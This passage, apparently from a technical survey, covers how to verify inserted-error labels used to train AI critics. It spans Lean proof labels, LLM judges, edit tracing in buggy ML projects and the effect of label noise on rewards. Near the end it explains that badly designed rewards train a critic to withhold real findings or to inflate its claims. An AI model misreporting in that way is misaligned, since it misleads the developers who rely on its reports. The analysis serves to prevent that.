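Many of the disputed errors were failures of formal technique, such as using an equation in the wrong direction. The judge considered between 77% and 93% of the marked steps in these categories sound, so the researchers removed the proofs whose first error was of this kind. Some false labels seem to remain. The judge found 13 of 30 marked steps sound in each of the two largest categories they kept, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds. These two categories make up at least half of the remaining incorrect proofs, so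 a fifth or more of the collection's incorrect proofs may have no error at the marked step. That estimate is based on one model's judgment of 60 steps.

Even so, a small model trained as a verifier on these Lean labels did better on four of five benchmarks than a copy trained on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 step labels written by people. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave both copies the same number of training updates.

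| Benchmark | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean labels |
|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (the project's own) | 60.3 | **74.7** |
| Hard2Verify | 63.1 | **72.8** |
| PRMBench | 43.3 | **47.4** |
| IMO-GradingBench | 57.0 | **66.4** |
| ProcessBench | **83.0** | 74.9 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because one collection contains complete proofs and the other contains short solutions. The first benchmark was made in the same way as the training data, so the other four are better evidence. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect, but haven't directly tested, that the loss on *ProcessBench* comes mostly from its labelling rule. They label a true step as wrong if its justification is missing, while *ProcessBench* does so only if the gap makes the solution invalid.

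A developer could insert errors into the 6,370 proofs labelled correct, after removing any that contain placeholders. They could alter one sentence and its Lean line together, then have a prover try to refute the altered claim using only what the proof had established by that point. A successful refutation would confirm both that the step is false and where the error is. The method doesn't work inside a proof by contradiction, where the assumptions are deliberately inconsistent, so Lean can refute any claim.

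## Using language models as judges of inserted errors

Running tests, comparing answers and checking proofs do not work for many kinds of work that a program cannot check, such as clinical summaries, historical claims, design choices and informal arguments about why an experiment worked. Unless a developer can pay experts to read every example, a language model has to judge whether the altered version is wrong.

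Suppose a summary of a drug trial reads: "The trial enrolled only adults. Relapses fell by 30% in the treated group. Doctors could consider the drug for adults who have relapsed before." A model makes four separate changes, each meant to insert an error.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| "for adults" becomes "for patients of any age" | Genuine error, because the trial included no children |
| "30%" becomes "20%" | Genuine error, but nothing in the summary reveals it |
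| "30%" becomes "almost a third" | Slightly imprecise |
| "only adults" becomes "nobody under 18" | No effect |

### What the judge sees

A judge that sees only the altered version has to find the error itself. It could notice that "patients of any age" goes beyond a trial of adults, but not that a figure had been changed to 20%. If it also sees the base, it will spot both changes, but the difference between the versions doesn't show which one is right. If it sees the label too, it only has to decide whether the label fits the change, but the label can mislead it, as comments announcing a bug misled Meta's detector.

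The change to 20% also poses a problem for the critic. A judge with the base could confirm this error, but a critic that sees only the summary could learn only to guess. It is therefore best to give the judge the label and the base, and also to ask it whether the error can be established from the critic's material alone.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how much the supporting evidence matters. Ghafouri took correct runs of AI agents working with electronic health records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open models judged the correct and faulty runs separately, without seeing the labels. The main measure, discrimination, is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their correct counterparts it flags, so a judge that flags everything scores 0.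 The results below are for judges told to examine each step.

| What the judge sees | Discrimination, final answer unchanged | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

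Without the returned data, the judges could not check whether the agent had reported a value correctly, and they flagged many correct runs. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching misreported values, perhaps because the reasoning can repeat the false value. A judge might be swayed in the same way if it sees the inserting model's argument that its change is an error.

The judge's instructions also matter. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 inserted errors that undermine the main claims of machine-learning papers. A fresh copy of the model that inserted each error then saw the claim, the altered passage, the explanation of the error and the original paper. It had to reject any change that openly announced an error or only pointed out a limitation the paper already had, and it rejected 66 of 13,179 changes.

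After further filtering, people checked 59 errors from each model and found 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's valid. The invalid ones restated assumptions, reframed simplifications or pointed out limitations already implicit in the paper. The judge was supposed to reject such changes but had passed these. It accepted 99% of candidates, so it couldn't do much to raise the proportion that were valid.

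### Making the judge show its grounds

To give a developer something to check, the judge can support its verdict by quoting the wrong passage, correcting it, explaining the consequences of the mistake and supplying a witness. For the "any age" error, the witness is the summary's first sentence, and a program can confirm that the quotation is in the text.

Calculated figures allow a stronger check, because a program can evaluate a formula. For a benchmark of errors in financial documents, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes asking GPT-4o to write out the formula behind an altered figure instead of judging the figure directly. Five experts then removed examples whose insertions had introduced unintended errors.

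An explanation of why an error matters is harder to verify. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into medical answers. A program first confirmed that each edit matched the changes the inserting model declared. A judge then checked that the intended error was present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text was still fluent. Answers that failed were retried once.

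Twelve clinical reviewers then examined 117 accepted examples, with two reviewers per example. In 80.3% of these reviews they judged that the error would change diagnosis or management, and the two reviewers agreed on 81 of the examples. Most disagreements concerned four kinds of error, including overconfidence and invented evidence. The other 19.7% of reviews do not all point to false labels, because an invented study is a real error even if it changes nobody's treatment. But they do suggest that the clinicians applied a stricter standard than "could plausibly affect", and a label that records severity needs that stricter standard.

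A judge can also look for evidence outside the example. Farrow and colleagues split 380 altered answers into separate claims and searched for support for each claim. This method flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the altered answers. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so these flags could be false alarms or unlisted errors. A developer who ran the search only on altered answers would not have seen them.

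### Factual claims and the evidence against them

*CECOR* describes a filter for claims whose truth depends on several facts. The researchers start with claims that passages from Wikipedia support. A model breaks each claim into steps, which are questions to answer, facts to verify and a conclusion to draw. It alters one step and turns the result back into a sentence. The altered claim must then pass five checks:

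1. Its length is within a set range.
2. It differs from the original.
3. It still takes at least two steps of reasoning to verify.
4. It reads fluently, according to a language model's score and its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds the wording.
5. The evidence contradicts it.

Only the fifth check tests whether the claim is false. The second removes exact copies but would pass a harmless paraphrase.

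One original claim is that José Echegaray worked in a wider range of professions than Graham Swift. The evidence describes Echegaray as an engineer and mathematician, among other things, and Swift as a writer. Changing "wider" to "narrower" produces a claim that the evidence contradicts, so the inserted error passes.

Requiring contradiction is stricter than requiring lack of support. If the altered claim said that Swift once studied engineering, the passages might neither support nor contradict it, and it might be true, but a filter that kept every unsupported claim would label it false. But the stricter rule works only with the right evidence. The researchers also ran an older method, LIFE, with passages found by a search engine instead of the ones supplied with the dataset. None of LIFE's altered claims passed its own filter, so the researchers trained it on unfiltered ones.

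To measure the value of the five checks, they trained models to correct false claims, with and without the filter, and used GPT-4o mini to score the corrections.

| Model | With the filter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 1B, after reinforcement learning on natural errors | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The filter helped each time, but the researchers removed all five checks together, so the gain may not come from the contradiction check. GPT-4o mini, one of the three judges, was also used inside the pipeline and supplied the reinforcement-learning reward. Its scores are hard to interpret on their own, since it gave the T5 model 0.43, while DeepSeek-V3 gave it 0.61 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 0.68. All three judged a system that corrects errors, and the filter might help a critic by a different amount.

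### A validator that separates real errors from minor ones

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a judge for mathematical proofs in which one model searches a solution for possible errors and another, the validator, checks whether each one is real. They did not test the validator on inserted errors, but it could check them in the same way, with the label in place of the proposed error.

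The validator reads the problem, the full solution and the stated error, and chooses one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example from the drug summary |
|---|---|---|
| Not real | The objection misreads the work or is mistaken | "Nobody under 18" |
| Minor | The objection is right but no reason to reject the work | "Almost a third" |
| Substantial | The objection is a reason to reject the work | "Patients of any age" |

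The instructions require the critic to restate the exact claim it disputes and to check that any counterexample satisfies all the claim's assumptions. They also distinguish a missing explanation from a false conclusion. A written policy for each collection of problems sets the line between minor and substantial. The policy for olympiad-style proofs treats a missing nontrivial argument as substantial, while the one for research-level problems accepts an expert's sketch. A developer labelling inserted errors needs a similar policy and has to make the critic apply it too.

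Nie and colleagues trained the validator on 1,687 examples. In 903 of them, a model had proposed an error in a valid solution, so the correct verdict was that the error was not substantial. The other 784 came from invalid solutions. For these, an untrained validator judged each proposed error five times with access to the reference answer, and the researchers kept the error only if the validator judged it substantial at least three times. They also dropped examples that the untrained validator got right every time without the reference. During training, the validator did not see the reference answer. The same arrangement suits inserted errors, because the developer already has the base to use as a reference.

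The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the recorded answer and 0 if it doesn't. For the 903 negative examples, "not real" and "minor" both get a reward of 1, so the training doesn't teach the validator to tell them apart. Reusing harmless changes as correct examples would require rewarding that distinction separately.

The comparison below uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones.

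| Benchmark | 16 votes on the whole solution | Untrained validator | Trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the number of votes needed for rejection using the same solutions they tested on. When they chose it using 100 other valid solutions, the untrained validator rejected 45 of the 58 invalid Putnam solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting on whole solutions rejected no solutions from either group.

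Vetting the proposed errors in invalid solutions improved the trained validator. It rejected 89.6% of the invalid Putnam solutions with vetting and 84.8% without, and vetting raised its scores on the other two benchmarks by 0.6 and 2.3 points. The labels on valid solutions needed vetting too. Experts had marked 42 of the Hard2Verify solutions correct at every step, but Nie and colleagues re-examined them and found five invalid.

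### How many of the kept examples are genuine

The reliability of the labels after judging depends on the share of candidates that are genuine (g), the share of genuine candidates the judge accepts (a), and the share of non-genuine candidates it accepts (b). The judge keeps g × a + (1 − g) × b of all candidates, and the share of kept candidates that are genuine is g × a divided by that total.

Suppose 70 of 100 candidates are genuine, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. It keeps 69 candidates, of which 63 (91.3%) are genuine. It rejects the other 31, including 7 with real errors, so using all the rejected candidates as examples of correct work would mislabel 23% of them.

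As with answer matchers, the result depends heavily on where the candidates come from. If only 30 in 100 candidates are genuine, the same judge keeps 27 of those 30 and 14 of the others, so about a third of the kept labels are false.

Developers often guess b, but they can estimate it by giving the judge harmless edits with invented error labels. Ghafouri included 60 harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an added trailing zero, but did not give them false labels. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test of judges of mathematical reasoning that used four faulty versions of each of 720 solutions, with an unedited version as a control.

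### More votes and more judges

Asking the same judge again reduces the random variation in its verdicts but doesn't correct mistakes it makes consistently. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, increasing the votes on whole solutions from 16 to 64 changed the share of invalid Putnam solutions rejected from 41.4% to 39.7%, and made no difference on FirstProof-Eval. Extra votes on stated errors helped more when the researchers allowed no false rejections. Under that condition, going from 10 votes to 30 raised the share of invalid FirstProof-Eval solutions rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%.

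A second judge can correct the first one's consistent mistakes only if it doesn't share them. Suppose each judge accepts a = 90% of genuine candidates and b = 20% of the others, and the developer keeps a candidate only if both accept it. If the judges' mistakes are independent, they both accept 81% of the genuine candidates and 4% of the others. If their mistakes have correlation ρ, those shares become a² + ρ × a × (1 − a) and b² + ρ × b × (1 − b).

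| Judges | Candidates kept | Genuine share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| One | 69.0% | 91.3% |
| Two, independent mistakes | 57.9% | 97.9% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 62.2% | 95.1% |
| Two, identical mistakes | 69.0% | 91.3% |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine models. At that correlation, about 4.9% of the kept labels are false, more than twice the 2.1% expected if the judges were independent. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. In half of these shared mistakes, the models wrongly answered "contradiction", although it was the right answer for only 16.5% of the items. This matters for filters like the one in *CECOR*, where a wrong verdict of contradiction lets a harmless change through as an error.

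A panel of n judges with correlation ρ between them is equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling product data, reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than three.

Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, judges' mistakes correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared mistakes.

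It still makes sense to use a judge from a different model family than the inserting model. If the inserting model has wrongly learned that a drug is unsafe for children, it may add a recommendation for children as an "error", and a copy of the model would probably confirm it. A model from a different family is less likely to have learned the same mistake. Checking the recommendation against a source document would be a better safeguard than either judge.

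Some kinds of error are hard for most judges to detect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found omissions harder to detect than any other flaw in a chain of reasoning. An omission leaves no faulty text to point to, so a developer should show the judge the removed passage and ask whether the rest of the work supplies the missing material.

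### Whether judging removes the hard errors

One objection to filtering with a judge is that it discards the hard errors a critic most needs to learn to catch. If a judge can confirm an error, it could presumably have found the error unaided, so the filter keeps only errors that current models already catch.

Checking a stated error should be easier than finding one, because it means examining one claim instead of searching the whole work for anything that might be wrong. Nie and colleagues compared the two tasks on FirstProof-Eval, using the same model for both. They measured AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen flawed item above a sound one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging stated errors. However, the two scores cover different items, and the reference verdicts on the stated errors came from another model,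 GPT-6 Astra, which may share some of the judge's mistakes.

The errors inserted into research papers provide a more direct test. After the judge had accepted nearly all of them, Xi and colleagues removed those that the inserting model rated too easy. They then gave a fresh copy of that model each altered paper, told it that the paper contained an error, and asked it to find the passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 47% of its remaining errors and GPT-5 found 53%. Xi and colleagues kept only the errors that the models missed, and the 90% and 97% validity rates from human review are for these errors. The judge had therefore confirmed many genuine errors that the same model had missed.

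Newer models would find more of the errors, but the gap between finding errors and confirming them also appears in other work. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewing manuscripts caught 12.1% of 145 verified errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% with a prompt that told them to verify the content. Neither model caught a reversed trend with the ordinary prompt.

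The objection holds for a judge that sees only the altered version, because that judge has to find the error before it can confirm it. Used as a filter, it would have discarded every error that Xi and colleagues kept. The objection also partly holds when the judge sees the label, because the genuine errors a judge rejects are unlikely to be a random sample. Farrow and colleagues gave a grader a criterion naming each type of medical error. The grader caught 90.6% of the invented evidence but only 61.8% of the treatment errors, so a filter built this way would leave a critic with too few treatment errors.

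Telling a judge which error to look for can also make it too likely to agree that the error is there. The same grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. Asking the judge to cite evidence against a study helps, because it then can't call the study invented just because it doesn't recognize it.

Keeping only the errors that a model misses can also raise the share of changes that do nothing, as it could with CriticGPT's bugs. Suppose a judge accepts 100 examples, 95 of them genuine, and a model then searches for the errors without help. If it finds half of the genuine errors and the developer keeps only the examples where it found nothing, about 47 genuine examples remain with the 5 false ones. The share of false labels rises from 5% to nearly 10%. It is safer to keep all the examples, record which errors the model found, and have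 people read mainly the ones it missed.

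## Checking that the label names the right error and the only one

A failing test confirms that the work is wrong, but the label could still name the wrong error. With lo = 3 and hi = 8, the counting function returns 2 instead of 3 for the list 3, 5, 8 whichever endpoint a model drops, so the test fails even if the label names the other endpoint.

The developer still has to find out whether the recorded change caused the failure, whether the description matches what the altered version does, and whether anything else is wrong.

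### Tracing a failure to one edit

The easiest check is to compare the model's record of its edits with the code. The model may record an edit it never made or leave one out, and a diff of the base and altered versions will reveal both mistakes. Wu and colleagues discard any recorded bug that does not appear in the altered code before they test the rest.

If the faulty version differs from the original by one edit, undoing that edit and seeing the test pass again confirms that it caused the failure. This isn't enough in *BuggyMLE*, where an agent makes many edits to a machine-learning project at once and a script accepts the edited project if it crashes or its score falls by more than three standard deviations. The agent gets feedback on rejected attempts and has up to five tries.

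Suppose the clean project's accuracy averages 0.900 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and an altered project counts as broken only if it scores below 0.888, three standard deviations under that average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a harmless edit will score that low about once in 740 runs. But a single run will usually miss a real bug that lowers the average to 0.891. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation and raises the limit to 0.894, so the check will usually catch that bug.

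Wu and colleagues then look for harmless edits in two passes. In the first, an agent undoes edits until the score recovers, starting with those most likely to matter, such as changes to the training objective, and leaving changes to logging until later. It never puts an edit back, and it marks the remaining edits as having no effect.

The second pass tries each edit alone on the clean project. If the agent runs out of turns, the remaining edits are marked untested, which is better than assuming they are harmless.

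The second pass is necessary because an agent that stops undoing edits when the score recovers can leave bugs behind. When Wu and colleagues asked models to repair projects with about ten injected edits, Claude Opus 5 restored the clean score in 69% of runs but removed the verified bugs in only 53%.

Wu and colleagues tested 364 inserted bugs one at a time, and 97 (26.6%) did not materially change the score on the test data. Three of these had an effect below the threshold, and the other 94 changed at most the validation score, which the project computes on data it sets aside during training. Some of the 94 may still be harmful, since developers use the validation score to choose between models, and code that computes it wrongly is faulty. Another edit shifted the labels by one position, which cut the test score to 0.017 but left the validation score at 0.953. Whether an edit counts as harmless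 therefore depends on which output the developer measures.

### Two edits that do harm only together

Suppose a project counts how many different integers in a list lie between lo and hi. One file removes repeated entries when it loads the list, and another removes them again just before counting. A model makes three edits, each in a different file:

- Edit A deletes the removal of repeats on loading.
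- Edit B deletes the removal of repeats before counting.
- Edit C rewrites `x >= lo` as `not (x < lo)`.

With lo = 3 and hi = 8, the list 3, 5, 5 should give 2. Either of the steps that remove duplicates is enough to give that answer, so neither edit A nor edit B changes the result on its own. Together they make the project count the 5 twice and return 3. Edit C never changes the result.

| Method | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
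|---|---|---|---|
| Undo A, then B, then C, until the test passes | Blamed | No effect | No effect |
| Undo C, then B, then A, until the test passes | No effect | Blamed | Blamed |
| Apply each edit alone to the clean project | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Start from the full patch and undo one edit at a time | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

Undoing edits cumulatively, as in Wu and colleagues' first pass, gives results that depend on the order, and can mislabel a harmless edit as a bug because it came early. Applying each edit alone, as in their second pass, finds no bug, although the project is broken. Their training data includes only bugs that do harm alone, so it would omit the one that A and B cause together. Omitting it is safe if the developer also removes A and B from the code, but leaving them in would create an unlisted error.

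Wei and colleagues use a check they call inverse mutation testing. They apply the whole patch and note which tests fail. Then, for each changed file, they undo the changes to that file alone, leaving the rest of the patch in place, and rerun the tests. If none of the failing tests now passes, the file wasn't needed for the bug and they reject the patch. This check would show that A and B are both needed, and would reject the patch because of C. But it works on whole files, so it would miss a harmless edit in the same file as a real bug.

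Undoing one edit at a time doesn't work when two bugs each break the same test. Suppose one edit drops the upper endpoint and another makes the function always return 0. Undoing either leaves the test failing, so neither seems to be needed for the failure. Applying each edit alone shows that both are bugs.

A developer can run both checks and treat an edit as part of the failure if it breaks a test alone or if removing it from the full patch makes a failing test pass. For ten edits this takes 20 runs, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. Both checks miss the case where edits A and B break a test only together, and D and E also break it only together, because no single edit is sufficient or necessary. One more run, with every edit named in the label undone, can catch this. If the test still fails, the label is incomplete.

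Edits A and B should share one label with two locations. Restoring either step repairs the project, so a critic that points to either one has found the error.

### Testing the description

The description of an error can be used to predict how the altered work will behave. If the counting function leaves out the upper endpoint, then with lo = 3 and hi = 8 it should return 0 for a list containing only 8 and 1 for a list containing only 3. If it leaves out the lower endpoint instead, the results will be reversed. Running both lists shows which endpoint is missing, whereas the list 3, 5, 8 would return 2 in either case. It helps if a person or model that has read the description but not the edit writes down these predictions before the run. The predictions should include at least one input on which the altered version is still right, because if they are all failures, a function that always returns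 0 could match them too.

Many descriptions are too loose for this, so a model has to judge whether the failure fits. *STAAGENT* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of judgment to test static analysers, programs that look for bugs in code without running it. A model reads one of an analyser's rules, writes a short Java program that breaks it, and writes a test to trigger the bug. If the test fails, a model reads the record of the failure and decides whether it fits the rule. If the fit is weak, the system revises the test up to a set number of times, and discards the program if the fit is still weak.

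One rule warns against taking the absolute value of a hash code, an integer that Java computes from an object. The smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, has no positive counterpart among 32-bit integers, so Java returns a negative number for its absolute value. The test uses a string with this hash code and requires a result of at least 0, so it fails as the rule predicts. A test that passed null instead of a string would also fail, and on nearly the same line, but with a null-pointer error unrelated to absolute values. Someone who checked only that the test failed would count either failure as confirmation.

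The judgments were often wrong. Nnorom and colleagues checked the validated programs by hand and found 79% accuracy with the two best models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder. DeepSeek's coding model validated more programs, but many of them did not contain the intended bug. Newer models would presumably do better, though some of the mistakes came from the tests rather than the judge. In one case, the test expected the exception that the bug caused, so it passed when the bug appeared, and the model concluded there was no bug. In another, the program created a thread and never started it. The description was accurate, but Java raises no error for an unused thread, so the test passed.

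Each bug that raises no error needs its own check. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for such bugs in the software used to build neural networks. The researchers list nine kinds, including wrong gradients, wrong outputs and misleading messages, and find that eight have no fully general test. They therefore start with a bug report about one function, and a model writes a program to look for the same fault in a function with a similar purpose. For example, a PyTorch function that reports whether a graphics processor supports a certain number format raised an exception on a machine with no graphics processor, when it should have returned False. The model adapts the check to the matching function for another type of processor.

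After the run, a model gets the original report, the reasons for expecting the same fault and the program's output, and decides whether the behaviour is a bug. This guards against false alarms, such as two runs that differ only because the program uses random numbers. Zhang and colleagues found 79 previously unknown bugs with the whole system, 31 of them silent. They looked for existing bugs rather than inserting any, but the same check suits inserted errors if the label replaces the bug report. The label then has to state which output is wrong and how to determine the correct one.

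A description can also claim too much. Many of the more realistic bugs in *BuggyMLE* are poor modelling choices, such as badly set label smoothing, a technique that makes a model's training targets less extreme. These choices lower the score on one dataset but might do no harm on another. The label "lowers the test score on this dataset" is accurate for such a bug, but "incorrect code" is not, and a critic that can't run the project can't confirm it.

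### Errors already in the base

None of these checks can detect an error that was in the base from the start, because undoing the insertion restores the base with that error still in it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from McAleese and colleagues, who ran a version of CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating, and the search found hundreds of errors in all.

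In a separate exercise, a second person, who saw no critique, rated answers that the first had called flawless and gave 6% of them a similarly poor rating. This rate is not directly comparable with the 24%, which covers only answers the critic had objected to. The 6% is a better guide to how many approved bases are bad, although some of it may reflect differences in taste, and the second rater will have missed some errors too. If 6% of 1,000 bases were bad and a developer made ten altered examples from each base, 600 of the 10,000 examples would have an unlisted error.

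Automatic audits can catch some projects that already contain errors before a bug is inserted. Wu and colleagues excluded 16 of their 200 training projects after an audit flagged unusually high scores. The likely cause was target leakage, where information about the correct answers reaches the model through its inputs. Unusually high scores are therefore worth investigating before inserting a bug.

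### Errors that the insertion adds

A model told to insert one error may insert two. Granger and colleagues checked only syntax and compilation, so they could not have detected a second new bug.

An added bug can also interact with one that was already there. In a small trial on 135 difficult programs, models repaired programs with both human and inserted bugs least often, and repaired none of those in C++. Granger and colleagues suggest that the bugs may hide or compound one another, but a program with two bugs also needs more repair work, and the trial was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

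When somebody reports an error that is not on the label, a developer can find its source with one input that exposes it. The developer runs that input on the base, on the altered version, and on a copy of the altered version with only the listed error repaired.

| Base | Altered version | Listed error repaired | Where the reported error comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | It is a consequence of the listed error |
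| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The insertion added an unlisted error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The base already had it |
| Right | Right | Right | This input does not show an error |

The expected answer has to come from the task, not from the base's own output.

### How a critic loses credit for a real error

Any scoring rule that treats the label as a complete list of errors will penalise a critic for finding an unlisted one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) shows this using 30 short works that a model wrote in Korean (ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Other models reviewed the works, and a program matched their findings to the 150 planted errors.

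Song states that the planted errors are not an exhaustive list, and that a correct report of a defect the work already had counts as a false positive. With GPT-5.4 as the reviewer, only 28.6% of findings matched a planted error. The share of correct findings could be higher, since nobody checked the others by hand. Across all the reviews by models other than the one that wrote the works, 1,995 findings matched no planted error. A keyword search attributed 187 of these to the reviewer's training, such as claims that a tool did not exist. The other 1,800 or so could be false alarms, real defects or failures of the matching program.

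Unlisted errors make a critic look worse than it is in an evaluation, and in training they change what it learns to report. Suppose a critic gets 1 for each finding that matches the label and loses 0.5 for each one that doesn't. If it reports an error that is certainly real, and the labels list a share q of real errors of that kind, it gets q − 0.5 × (1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is more than a third. When the inserting model often plants that kind of error, q is close to 1 and the average is positive, but when the kind occurs only in the bases, q is 0 and the critic loses 0.5 for every correct report.

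The value of q needed to justify reporting is higher when the critic is unsure that the error is real. If it assigns a 60% probability to the error being real, reporting increases the expected reward only when q is above about 56%. Training against incomplete labels therefore trains a critic to withhold doubtful findings that would be worth reporting if the labels were complete.

### Searching again

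A developer can reduce the number of unlisted errors by having another model search the work for errors before training starts. The model should search the original version first, because an error there carries over to every example made from it. It should then search the altered version for any unlisted errors the insertion added.

The choice of reviewer affects how many errors are found. Song compared pairs of reviews, each from a fresh session that saw only the finished work. Two reviews by the model that wrote the works found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%), while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). But GPT-5.4 may just be the stronger reviewer. On the 29 works where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 planted errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The program that matched findings to planted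 errors also had known weaknesses, such as crediting a finding that named the right line but the wrong problem.

Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, so a second search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no errors remain. Estimating the remaining errors from the overlap between two searches, as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice, makes a dataset look cleaner than it is, because errors that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. In Song's data, one review found 56 planted errors, the other found 64, and both found 35 of the same ones. If the reviews were independent, the estimated total would be 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102, but the true total was 150.

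### Scoring only the listed errors

Another remedy is to credit the critic for each listed error it finds and ignore its other findings. This avoids penalizing the critic for reporting real errors missing from the list, but it also leaves invented errors unpenalized. McAleese and colleagues found that the chance of catching a bug rises with the number of claims in a critique, so a critic trained this way would learn to make as many claims as it could.

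The developer can reintroduce a penalty for false alarms by applying it only to work that has strong evidence of being correct, such as functions tested on every small input, proofs that Lean accepts or edits confirmed to be harmless. This works only if the clean examples look like the ones with inserted errors. If all the clean examples are short functions, the critic can learn to report few errors in short functions and invent them everywhere else.

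CriticGPT's human raters judged invented bugs separately from missed ones, so a correct finding that the label doesn't mention doesn't have to count as invented if the rater recognises it as correct.

### Having people settle disputed findings

Human review is the most dependable remedy and the most expensive. If people confirm 24% of the findings they check, as they did for the answers rated flawless, they have to read about four findings to add one error to the labels. Those reviewers could see the critique, so persuasive but false critiques may have convinced some of them. Mixing in a few findings that the developer knows to be false would show how often this happens.

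McAleese and colleagues caught more problems and met fewer invented ones when they prioritized the critiques their reward model scored highly. The severity that a reviewing model assigns is less useful for ranking findings. In Song's data, models from outside the writing model's family rated 70.0% of their matched findings and 54.7% of their unmatched ones as major or critical.

Repeated objections across copies of the same base can also point to an unlabelled error. Suppose critics object to the same line in ten altered versions of one program, although the ten inserted errors are all elsewhere. Either the base has an error on that line or the critics share a mistaken belief about correct code, and one review settles the question for all ten versions. If the error is real, the developer can add it to the ten labels, or repair the base and insert the errors again.

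## How much mislabelling critic training can tolerate

Every filter lets some false labels through, and repeatedly tightening the filters eventually discards too many genuine errors. The harm from the remaining false labels depends on their distribution as well as their number. A critic can learn the right behaviour even when a large minority of its labels are false, provided they fall at random, but a few per cent can teach it the wrong behaviour if they all fall on one recognisable kind of work.

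### Random mistakes weaken the reward

Suppose a critic gives a verdict on a piece of work, and let r be 1 if the verdict is really right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer can't observe r, so the critic earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. Because some labels are false, a wrong verdict earns the reward at some rate a, and a right verdict misses it at some rate b. On average, then, a wrong verdict earns a and a right one earns 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

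expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

If a is 5% and b is 15%, a right verdict gets an average reward of 0.85 and a wrong one gets 0.05, compared with 1 and 0 under perfect labels. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but right verdicts still get more reward, as they do whenever a + b is below 1. When a + b equals 1, both verdicts get the same average reward, so the critic has nothing to learn from. When a + b is above 1, wrong verdicts get more reward.

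When the only possible verdicts are "flawed" and "correct", a false label means the wrong verdict earns the reward and the right one does not. Both a and b then equal p, the share of false labels, and the gap is 1 − 2p. So in principle the critic can learn as long as fewer than half the labels are false.

Learning slows down long before that point. The number of examples needed to tell a better behaviour from a worse one grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. With 10% of labels false, the critic needs about 1.6 times as many examples as with perfect labels, rising to about 2.8 times at 20%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. A developer with a fixed dataset can therefore have too few examples even when the formula still gives the right direction.

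The formula also applies to a model that learns to output a probability, such as a process reward model. Let a be the share of correct steps labelled as wrong, and b the share of wrong steps labelled as correct. If a given kind of step is wrong with probability q, it will be labelled as wrong with probability a + (1 − a − b) × q, and a well-trained model will output that number. With a at 10% and b at 0, the model gives a score of 0.5 to steps that are wrong only 44% of the time. It still ranks the steps correctly, but a cut-off of 0.5 flags too many of them. Raising the cut-off to 0.55 corrects this.

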